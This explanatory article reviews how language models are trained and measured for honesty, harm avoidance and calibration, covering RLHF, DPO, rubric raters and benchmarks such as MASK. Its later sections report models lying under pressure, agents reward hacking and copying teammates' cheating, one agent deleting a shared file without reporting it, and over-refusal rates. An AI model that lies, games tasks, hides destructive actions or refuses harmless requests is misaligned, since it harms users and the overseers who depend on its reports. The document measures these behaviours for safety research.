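# Training and steering language models to be honest, safe and trustworthy at the same time

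## Honesty, safety and the way preference training works

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first train it on a very large body of text and then train it further to behave as an assistant. In much of this second stage, people or other models compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers want the resulting model to be useful, truthful, safe and candid about what it does not know, but these aims can conflict in a single request.

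A parent might tell a model that their four-year-old has the flu, that antibiotics kill the flu virus, and that they have adult antibiotic tablets left over from last winter. They ask the model to confirm their plan to use the tablets and work out a child's dose, without a lecture. The most obliging answer would do both. But antibiotics act on bacteria, not viruses, so an honest answer would contradict the parent. A safe answer would withhold the dose, because guessing a small child's dose from adult tablets could cause serious harm.

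Honesty and harm avoidance are both trust properties, meaning measurable respects in which a model can be trusted. A model is honest if it says what it believes and does not create false beliefs by omission. It is truthful if what it says is in fact true, whatever it believes. A model can be one without being the other. If its training text had left a model with the parent's mistaken belief about antibiotics, confirming that belief would be honest but untruthful. If a better-informed model confirmed the belief to please the parent, it would be neither honest nor truthful. A model that replied only that antibiotics have saved millions of lives would be truthful but dishonest, because it would leave the parent believing the plan was sound.

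Truthfulness is much easier to measure than honesty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on preferences. The researchers measured truthfulness because measuring honesty would have meant comparing each output with the model's "belief", which they had no way to read.

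Harm avoidance, or "safety" in the narrow sense, means declining to give help that would cause serious harm, such as the dose in the example. The usual failure in the other direction is over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. If the parent had asked only why antibiotics do not work on flu, a model that refused because the message mentioned a child and a drug would be over-refusing.

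A model has factual calibration if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the illnesses it calls viral with 80% confidence are viral. It has faithful calibration if its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. A model could have faithful calibration without factual calibration if it accurately reported an internal confidence that was too high.

The same message could also test fairness, by checking whether the answer changes with the parent's name or dialect, and privacy, by checking whether the model later mentions the child's illness in front of someone who should not hear of it. Researchers choose different sets of qualities to test. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy.

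Most pharmacists would tell the parent that antibiotics won't help and that the child shouldn't take the tablets, then explain how to keep the child comfortable and when to call a doctor. The hard part is training a model to give that answer instead of the agreeable one or a flat refusal.

### Where "helpful, honest, harmless" came from

The combined goal is usually called "helpful, honest and harmless". Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed these three criteria for an assistant in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They chose the words partly because they were easy to remember, and conceded that all three were ambiguous. Their definitions are broader than the words suggest. Helpfulness includes redirecting an ill-informed request, so by their definition confirming the parent's mistake would not count as help. Honesty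 includes calibration and accuracy about the model's own abilities.

Askell and colleagues also argued that many conflicts among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are superficial. If harm is never in a person's interest and people value honesty, then properly helping one person already includes being honest with them and not harming them. Conflicts between people are harder, since no assistant can fully serve two people who want incompatible things. The flu example is one of these, because the parent wants a dose and the child, who is not in the conversation, must not be given one.

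In 2022 researchers moved from defining the goal to training for it at large scale. Ouyang and colleagues adopted the words "helpful, honest and harmless" for InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness but did not focus on honesty, because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might teach it better. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counted the framework among the most influential in the field. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticize it in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, arguing that the goals are in tension with each other and that the field neglects the trade-off between user-friendliness and deception.

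Developers now tend to work from longer documents and report results for each property separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 names a written constitution as the source of the values that training aims to instill, and gives separate results for harmful requests, over-refusal, honesty under pressure and factual accuracy.

### Preference training, step by step

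Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are predicted to prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between training a model to imitate example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. RLHF is used where no program can check the answer, as with the parent's message.

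Preference training starts with a model that has learned from its sources, including their mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as selecting from what the model has learned. For example, a developer wants the model to be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, produces that answer. Training minimizes

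$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the examples. The formula rewards resemblance: the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the demonstrator's words. InstructGPT's SFT set covered about 13,000 prompts. Imitation has a built-in weakness where honesty is concerned, and Askell and colleagues saw it early. A model can copy the manner of a humble, honest expert while its statements about itself remain inaccurate. If a pediatrician's example answer contains "I'm quite sure", the model learns to write "I'm quite sure", however shaky its own grasp of the subject.

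Developers next have the model produce several answers to a prompt and ask people which they prefer, because judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Each pair records which answer won but not why, and the reason depends heavily on the labelers' instructions. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two separate sets of comparisons. In one, workers picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, which training then treated as the loser. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Under those instructions, the answer with the dose could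 win in training and lose in the evaluation.

The comparisons then train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. It is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns two such scores into a prediction. The probability that a rater prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the leader, and a lead of two points predicts 88%. With $y_w$ as the answer that won and $y_l$ as the one that lost, the reward model minimizes

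$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

This loss is low when the reward model scores the winner above the loser and high when it makes a confident mistake. If the model gives one answer a two-point lead, the loss is 0.13 when the rater agreed and 2.13 when the rater chose the other answer. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, so a high score doesn't mean that an answer is good in absolute terms. If both answers to the parent are false, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns to score it higher.

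Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

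The first term rewards answers that raters would probably like. The second, the KL penalty, keeps the trained model close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those it learned from, and because without the penalty the language model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

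The exact solution shows how much protection this gives. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$, then rescales so that the total is one. Suppose the SFT model corrects the parent as often as it confirms the mistake, and the reward model scores the confirmation one point higher because raters liked its warmth. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model confirms the mistake 2.7 times as often as it corrects it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it confirms it about 22,000 times as often. Real training only approaches this optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction. The penalty controls how strongly the reward affects training, but it cannot fix a reward that ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

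Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that runs this solution backwards. If the ideal model follows from the reward, then the reward can also be written in terms of the model: it equals $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the comparisons can train the language model directly, with $s_\theta$ in place of the reward model's score:

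$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The formula rewards a model for raising the preferred answer's probability, relative to where it started, by more than the rejected answer's. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training, which makes it much simpler and cheaper to run. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO's equivalence to RLHF depends on an implicit assumption and can fail. For the parent's question, the choice of method matters less than the data, because both methods learn from the same pairs and will teach the wrong answer if the raters preferred it.

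### When the rater is a model

Preference training can use a model as the rater instead of a person. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's judgments. They wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticize and revise its own answers according to them, and used the revised answers for supervised fine-tuning. A model then read pairs of answers to harmful prompts and picked the better answer in each pair according to a stated principle. The researchers trained the reward model on these choices and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. One motive was to reduce over-refusal, because crowdworkers in the group's earlier work had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts.

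The instructions to such a rater can be short. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the rater model receives Claude's full constitution, a prompt and several candidate answers. It writes two or three sentences on which answer best fits the constitution, then gives that answer's number.

The other common form is the rubric, a list of criteria for answers to a particular prompt, often with weights, which a grading model checks one by one. For the parent's message, it might include "states that antibiotics do not act on viruses" and "gives no dose for the leftover tablets". *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision where no program can verify the answer. In both, a language model interprets natural language and generates the training signal, which is how *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*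 (2026) describes the wider family of methods. A small amount of human writing therefore produces a lot of training signal.

AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheap. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more and a model's at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while model data are consistent and biased. That difference matters for trust properties because human raters make different mistakes, many of which cancel out, while a rater model that shares the parent's error about antibiotics will reward it every time the subject comes up. Lambert judges that AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, and Anthropic still uses crowd workers for preference selection.

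### Activations and metacognition

The methods so far work on a model's outputs. A second family works on its activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. Each list can hold thousands of numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space specifies how much to raise or lower each number relative to the others. There is some reason to expect a behavior to correspond to a direction, because much of a model's computation takes weighted sums of activations, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along one direction. In a standard reward model, for example, a single linear layer is trained to turn the activations at the end of an answer into a score, which deliberately creates a direction for "a rater would like this". Whether a model forms a usable direction for honesty without such training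 is an empirical question. If it does, a developer could shift the activations along that direction while the model runs, which is the idea behind activation steering.

In people, metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer was a guess. A language model has metacognitive ability to the extent that it can monitor, judge and report its own knowledge, confidence or conduct, and metacognitive training tries to improve this. This functional definition does not imply that the model is conscious. When answering the parent, such a model would separate what it has good grounds for (antibiotics do not act on the flu virus) from what it cannot know from a text message (whether the child also has a bacterial infection), and word its answer accordingly. Askell and colleagues already included honesty about the model's internal state in their definition, "insofar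 as that information is available to it". They expected that some of this training could be done without human raters, because stated confidence can be checked against the facts.

When a rater chooses between two answers, the choice reflects a mix of accuracy, kindness, caution and style, which the reward model reduces to a single number. Training then raises that number in whatever way is easiest, which may or may not make the model more honest. This raises the question of whether one preference signal can train several trust properties at once. If it cannot, developers have to add separate signals for separate properties, training aimed at the model's knowledge of itself, or direct changes to its activations. Each addition may disturb a property it was not meant to change.

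## Choosing the properties and measuring each one separately

To find out whether one preference signal improves several trust properties, developers need to measure each property with its own test. In a single "trustworthiness" score, a gain in politeness can hide a loss in truthfulness.

To test honesty on requests like the one from the parent with leftover antibiotics, a tester needs prompts where a dishonest answer is both possible and tempting, and a rule for what counts as a failure. Some answers will be neither honest nor dishonest, because the model refuses or changes the subject. The tester must decide how to score those answers and which cases to include when calculating the percentage. These two decisions can determine which model scores higher.

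Developers now list many properties to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate headings for safe completions, jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users and obeying restrictions, among others. But a long list helps little if a test doesn't measure the property it is named after. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 medical questions and calls the share of true answers "honesty". A model with better medical training data would score higher, even if it was just as willing to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers often make this mistake. It cites, for example, a 2023 Anthropic document that defined its honesty evaluations as testing for "accurate and factual information".

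### Separating lies from mistakes

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, measures how readily a model repeats plausible falsehoods, many of them popular misconceptions. A question might ask, for example, whether antibiotics cure the flu. It is the best-known test that people mistake for an honesty test. A model can fail by faithfully reporting a misconception it has absorbed, or pass even if it would say the opposite to please a customer. Scores have tracked how much models know. Larger models did worse at first because they repeated misconceptions more often, but Ren and colleagues note that even larger models reversed the trend.

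MASK, which researchers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in March 2025, compares a model with itself. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Each also contains a pressure prompt, which sets up a situation where a false statement about the proposition would serve some other goal. For the poverty rate, the prompt might ask the model to draft a press statement for a client who wants a lower figure. People wrote the pressure prompts, and the researchers then generated the propositions from them automatically.

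The test runs in these steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt.
2. Without the pressure, the tester asks the model about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that related answers agree.
3. A second language model, acting as judge, reads each response and extracts the position it takes. "Some people say" counts as no position.
4. A program compares the positions.

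Let $S$ be the model's statement under pressure, $B$ the belief it expresses in response to the neutral questions, and $T$ the truth. The model lies if $S \neq B$ and is inaccurate if $B \neq T$. The test for lying doesn't use $T$, so a model can't improve its honesty score simply by holding truer beliefs.

The pressure prompts must give the model a reason to lie without changing its beliefs. If a prompt offered "new evidence" that poverty had fallen, the model's belief might change, and its false statement would no longer be a lie. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded such prompts, along with matters of opinion and obvious fiction.

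They tested 30 models. Among ten leading ones, the share of examples on which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. For 27 models, they also compared the scores with the amount of computation used in training, a rough measure of scale. Larger models tended to score higher on accuracy and lower on honesty. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

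The negative figure needs some caution, because the headline honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Evasions count in the model's favor, and so do cases where the neutral questions revealed no consistent belief. No model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's headline score works out at 73.4%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a one-person replication project, points out that a case without a consistent belief counts as "not a lie" for honesty but as incorrect for accuracy. A small model that answers inconsistently therefore scores higher on honesty and lower on accuracy. Since larger models answer more consistently, the scoring rule could explain some of the opposite movement in the two scores. The safer conclusion is that scale did not make models honest, since even the best of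 the ten leading models lied in about a quarter of cases.

The replication added seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with scale, and most of the seven fit the earlier honesty trend, but two were much more honest than that trend predicts and were also at or near the top for accuracy. This is consistent with Ren and colleagues' explanation that honesty scores depend on design decisions and fine-tuning as well as on what the model had already learned. The scores also depend on the instructions a model receives, so two MASK scores are comparable only if the testers used the same instructions. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that asked for honesty raised the score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B, and a method that works on the models' activations also helped.

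### Does the model believe the opposite?

Calling a statement a lie requires showing that the speaker believes something else. A tester might look for a person's diary or motive, but the usual evidence of a language model's beliefs is more of its own text. A contradiction in that text has several possible explanations. The model may have no settled belief, the prompt may have changed what it believes, or it may be playing a part without expecting anyone to believe it. The model's answer to a neutral prompt may also be false, in which case a model that misleads people consistently would look honest.

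MASK handles the first two possibilities fairly well, through repeated questions and careful prompts, but it is weaker on role-play. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which somebody could plausibly be deceived, but they did not check for intent case by case. They did take GPT-4o out of its assigned role after it had responded to a pressure prompt and ask it about that response. Its reports agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where the label was clearly honest or clearly a lie. In a separate check on 150 examples, people who followed the judging steps by hand agreed with the automatic pipeline 86.4% of the time.

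Both checks are encouraging, but neither can detect a model that gives the same false account however it is questioned. A MASK score is best read as how often a model's answers under pressure contradict its answers without pressure. The reason for a false answer about antibiotics hardly matters to the parent, but it matters a great deal to a developer, because a model that lacks the correct information needs better information, while a model that has it and still answers falsely needs different incentives.

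MASK also leaves out deception by omission. If a model were asked whether antibiotics cure the flu and replied that they have saved millions of lives, the reply would not count as a lie, because the model did not say whether they cure the flu.

Some dishonest conduct is easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know what the model believes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or takes a prohibited action. An automated monitor checks the record of the model's reasoning and actions for cheating. The monitor can miss cases, so the institute treats the cheating rates as lower bounds. This measurement is more reliable than a belief test but narrower, since a model can deceive someone without breaking any rule of the task.

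### Testing refusals from both sides

A simple way to test harm avoidance is to send a model harmful requests and count how many it declines. A model that declines everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble the harmful ones. For example, a model that reacts to the words "tablets" and "four-year-old" will decline both "How many of these tablets should I give my four-year-old?" and "My four-year-old has just swallowed some of these tablets, how many are dangerous?" Refusing to answer the second question could itself do harm.

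Suppose model A declines 98% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while model B declines 95% and 3%. On harmful requests alone, A looks safer. But if 1% of 10,000 real requests are harmful, A answers 2 harmful requests and declines 3,960 harmless ones, while B answers 5 and declines 297. Whether three fewer harmful answers justify 3,663 extra refusals depends on how bad those answers are, which the developer has to judge when setting pass marks before release. A test of harmful requests alone doesn't show this tradeoff. Pooling everything into one accuracy figure isn't much better, because the figure depends on how many requests of each kind the tester included.

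The risk also depends on how many times an attacker tries. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specializes in them, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not, someone who tried 50 times against a 1.4% chance would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

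A model can also refuse in order to admit ignorance, and this kind of refusal needs the same two-sided measurement. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) proposes two scores that compare a model before and after training. The prudence score measures how often the trained model admits that it doesn't know, on questions that neither version answers correctly. The over-conservativeness score measures how often the trained model declines to answer questions that the original model answered correctly.

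Suppose the original model got 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it declines to answer 30 of the other 40 and gets the remaining 10 wrong, so its prudence is 75%. It also declines 12 of the 60 it used to get right, so its over-conservativeness is 20%. Yang and colleagues average prudence with one minus over-conservativeness, which gives 77.5% here. A model that never declines gets 50%, as does one that always declines, so the score rewards neither habit. Its weakness is that it treats a correct answer from the original model as knowledge, although some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. Yang and colleagues call it an honesty score, but it measures whether a model declines when it should, and would not detect the kind of lie that MASK tests for.

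### Scoring stated confidence

A model doesn't have to choose between answering and declining. It can answer and state how sure it is. The Brier score grades such statements. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, take the gap between that number and the stated confidence, square it, and average over all the answers:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence stated for answer $i$ and $o_i$ is 1 or 0. Lower is better. Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 answers right and claims 90% confidence each time. Each right answer adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The total is 3.30 and the score is 0.33. If the model claims 60% instead, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one 0.36, and the score falls to 0.24. The answers are the same, but the second model's confidence matches its record.

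When a model states the same confidence $p$ every time and is right a share $a$ of the time, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Brier} = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The first part is the calibration error. It is zero when $p = a$, so overstating or understating confidence doesn't improve the score. The second part depends only on accuracy, so this test can also reflect how much a model knows. A model that is right 9 times in 10 but has a stated confidence of only 70% scores $0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13$. It beats the perfectly calibrated model at 0.24 because it is right more often, even though its stated confidence is 20 points too low. Comparing the calibration of two models therefore requires looking at the first part separately.

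Calibration alone isn't enough either. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer is calibrated if it is right 60% of the time, but it gives the parent no idea which answers to double-check. Suppose it instead assigns 80% to five of ten answers and gets four right, and assigns 40% to the other five and gets two right. It is still right 6 times in 10 and perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.20 because its confidence now separates better answers from worse ones. All of this concerns factual calibration, and faithful calibration needs different scores.

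### Current models do well on one test and badly on another

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how much these properties can differ within one model. In Gray Swan's test of reward hacking (cheating to complete a task), it cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate in the tracker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

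The same model does much worse when it doesn't know a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts 3,000 questions to each model without access to tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and keeps the questions private. It reports accuracy separately from what it calls the hallucination rate. This is the share of questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), that rate is 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on accuracy. The firm's tests of other companies' models in fall 2026 gave very different rates, including 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Set beside the cheating figures, the order reverses:

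| Model | Runs with cheating, Gray Swan | Guesses among questions not answered correctly, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8.0–19.5% (range for Gemini 4 models) | 11% |

The table shows that neither score can stand in for the other, since GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score in the first column and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best in the second. Users care about both kinds of dishonesty because a faked result and a bluffed answer each give them unwarranted confidence. Four models are too few to show that low cheating goes with more guessing in general, and Artificial Analysis ran Gemini 4 Carbon at a "high" effort setting and the others at "max".

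Neither column measures overall harm. The guessing rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it doesn't show how often the model gives false answers across all questions. A model with 50% accuracy and a 59% guessing rate gives wrong answers to about 30% of all questions. One with 20% accuracy and a 40% guessing rate gives wrong answers to 32%, despite its lower guessing rate.

Cheating rates vary much more among the other models. Faisal gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5, between 16.6% and 44.1% for four models with downloadable weights, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large are meaningful, but small ones may not be, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching the rates of GPT-6.2 Astra at the low end and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) at the high end. The ranking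 also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

A low cheating rate in one setting may not carry over to others. Gray Swan's figures come from agents on set tasks. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Labeling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent copying. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and OpenAI lists this "evaluation awareness" as a limitation of its alignment results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

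The scores in the table can't show whether OpenAI's training method prevents cheating or Google's prevents bluffing, because the companies start from different models and data, and each changes many things at once. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Even a comparison between two OpenAI models would mix the effects of all these changes. To learn how preference training affects each property, researchers need to train one model on preferences while holding everything else fixed, and run all the tests before and after.

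## Training on general human preferences and checking every property

Li and colleagues ran this kind of experiment in 2024 on four models that had only learned to predict text. Three were from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights, and the fourth was Llama-7B. The researchers trained each model on about 100,000 comparisons from the helpful-and-harmless data that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and ran the same five tests before training, after SFT and after preference training.

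During SFT, the models learned to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. Li and colleagues then trained one copy of each SFT model with PPO and another with DPO. The reward model used for PPO matched the human choice on 69% of held-out comparisons. Both copies started from the same weights, so any change after SFT came from the preference step.

| Property | What the model had to do | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
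|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognize 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% fewer misses | SFT, then PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Continue about 1,200 sentences that tend to provoke offensive text | Negligible | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall afterwards |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% more agreement | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Answer 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA | 25% lower accuracy | SFT |
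| Privacy | Keep personal details secret in 1,800 prompts | 12% more leaks | PPO and DPO |

The percentages compare each score with its starting value. The models initially failed to call 56.8% of wrong actions wrong. That share fell to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO, which was the only clear improvement but still meant missing about two in five. The share of stereotyped statements the models agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%.

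The toxicity result is the easiest to explain, because Li and colleagues also ran their toxicity classifier on the training data. It rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT taught the models to imitate every preferred answer, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO then pushed them away from the rejected answers, which were more often toxic, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

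The data may also explain why SFT caused most of the harm to truthfulness and fairness in Li and colleagues' experiment, before any training with a reward for pleasing raters. A language model had written both answers in each pair, so SFT trained the model to imitate mediocre answers, each only the better of two replies from an early assistant. InstructGPT's SFT stage used answers that people had written.

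Most of the extra privacy leaks, by contrast, appeared during PPO and DPO. The test prompt contained several people's phone numbers or other details, with an instruction to keep them private. The user then asked for one of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the comparisons, especially those about helpfulness, made the models more willing to do what the user had just asked without teaching them why the earlier instruction mattered.

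### Did the models just say "yes" more often?

Every action in the ethics test was wrong, so the right answer was always "Yes, this is wrong". The stereotype test contained only biased statements, to which the right answer was always "No, I don't agree". A model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on ethics and the worst possible score on stereotypes. After training, the models' ethics scores improved and their stereotype scores worsened, which is what would happen if training had simply made them more likely to say "yes".

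Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness comparisons taught the models to agree with users, and that this raised the stereotype score. They don't extend this explanation to the ethics score, and doing so is an inference that their experiment can't confirm or rule out.

The way the researchers asked the questions and recorded the answers makes this more plausible. Each prompt ended with "Between Yes and No, I choose", and they recorded only the model's final answer, generated with almost no randomness. A model whose probability of saying "yes" rose from 45% to 55% would therefore have switched its answer from "no" to "yes". If the models were close to undecided on many prompts, a small general shift toward "yes" could have changed both scores a lot.

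The inference doesn't fully explain why "yes" answers rose by fewer than 20 percentage points on the ethics questions but by more than 40 on the stereotypes. The stereotype prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, so any learned habit of agreeing with the user could have added to a general preference for "yes". Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would help to show whether the models were just saying "yes", because a model doing that would call those actions wrong too. Without that check, the ethics result is weak evidence that preference training improved the models' moral judgment.

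### Small models and data with no honesty labels

The models were small and are now old. Each question on the truthfulness test has four or five options, so guessing scores 20% to 25%, and before training the smallest model failed to repeat any of the options on about 8% of the questions. A fall in such a model's accuracy could reflect a change in how it picks options as much as a change in how well it tells true claims from false ones. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models because earlier research found that larger models are not automatically more trustworthy. But newer models differ in more than size, and the effect of size is hard to judge even among the models they tested, because the smallest had a learning rate 50 times higher than the two largest during SFT.

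The training data limit the conclusion further. Anthropic's workers judged honesty only together with helpfulness, and nobody labeled privacy. The experiment also had no control group of models fine-tuned on unrelated text, so it's unclear how much of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. The result therefore supports only the claim that developers can't rely on general preference data to improve a property the labels don't cover. It doesn't show that preference training must damage truthfulness or fairness, and training on data aimed at those properties might have different results.

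### Tracing a change back to its training examples

If some comparisons do harm, a developer would like to find and remove them. The direct way is to leave out one comparison, retrain the model and see what changes, but that would take about 100,000 training runs. Li and colleagues instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect of each training example from a single trained model. For a training example $z$ and a test example $z'$, the influence is

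$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = -\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ shows how much the loss on $z$ would change if each weight moved slightly. When two examples have similar gradients, a weight change that helps the model fit one also helps it fit the other. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves, and its inverse corrects the comparison for that curvature.

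Suppose a model had only two parameters and $H$ made no difference. A training gradient of $(2, 1)$ and a test gradient of $(1, 3)$ give an influence of $-(2 + 3) = -5$. The negative sign means that giving this training example more weight would lower the loss on the test example, making that answer more likely. If the test gradient were $(1, -3)$, the influence would be $+1$, and the extra weight would make the answer less likely.

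The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has a row and a column for every weight, or about 49 quintillion entries. Li and colleagues used DataInf, an approximation that works one layer at a time and avoids inverting the full matrix. DataInf is more accurate when training has changed relatively few numbers, so they first compressed each layer's change into a much smaller form.

Each test example paired a model's answer before a training stage with its answer afterwards. The score estimates how far a training comparison pushed the model from the old answer toward the new one. Scores for SFT and DPO used the loss from that stage. Scores for PPO used the reward model's loss, so they show which comparisons shaped the reward model, which affects the language model's behavior only indirectly.

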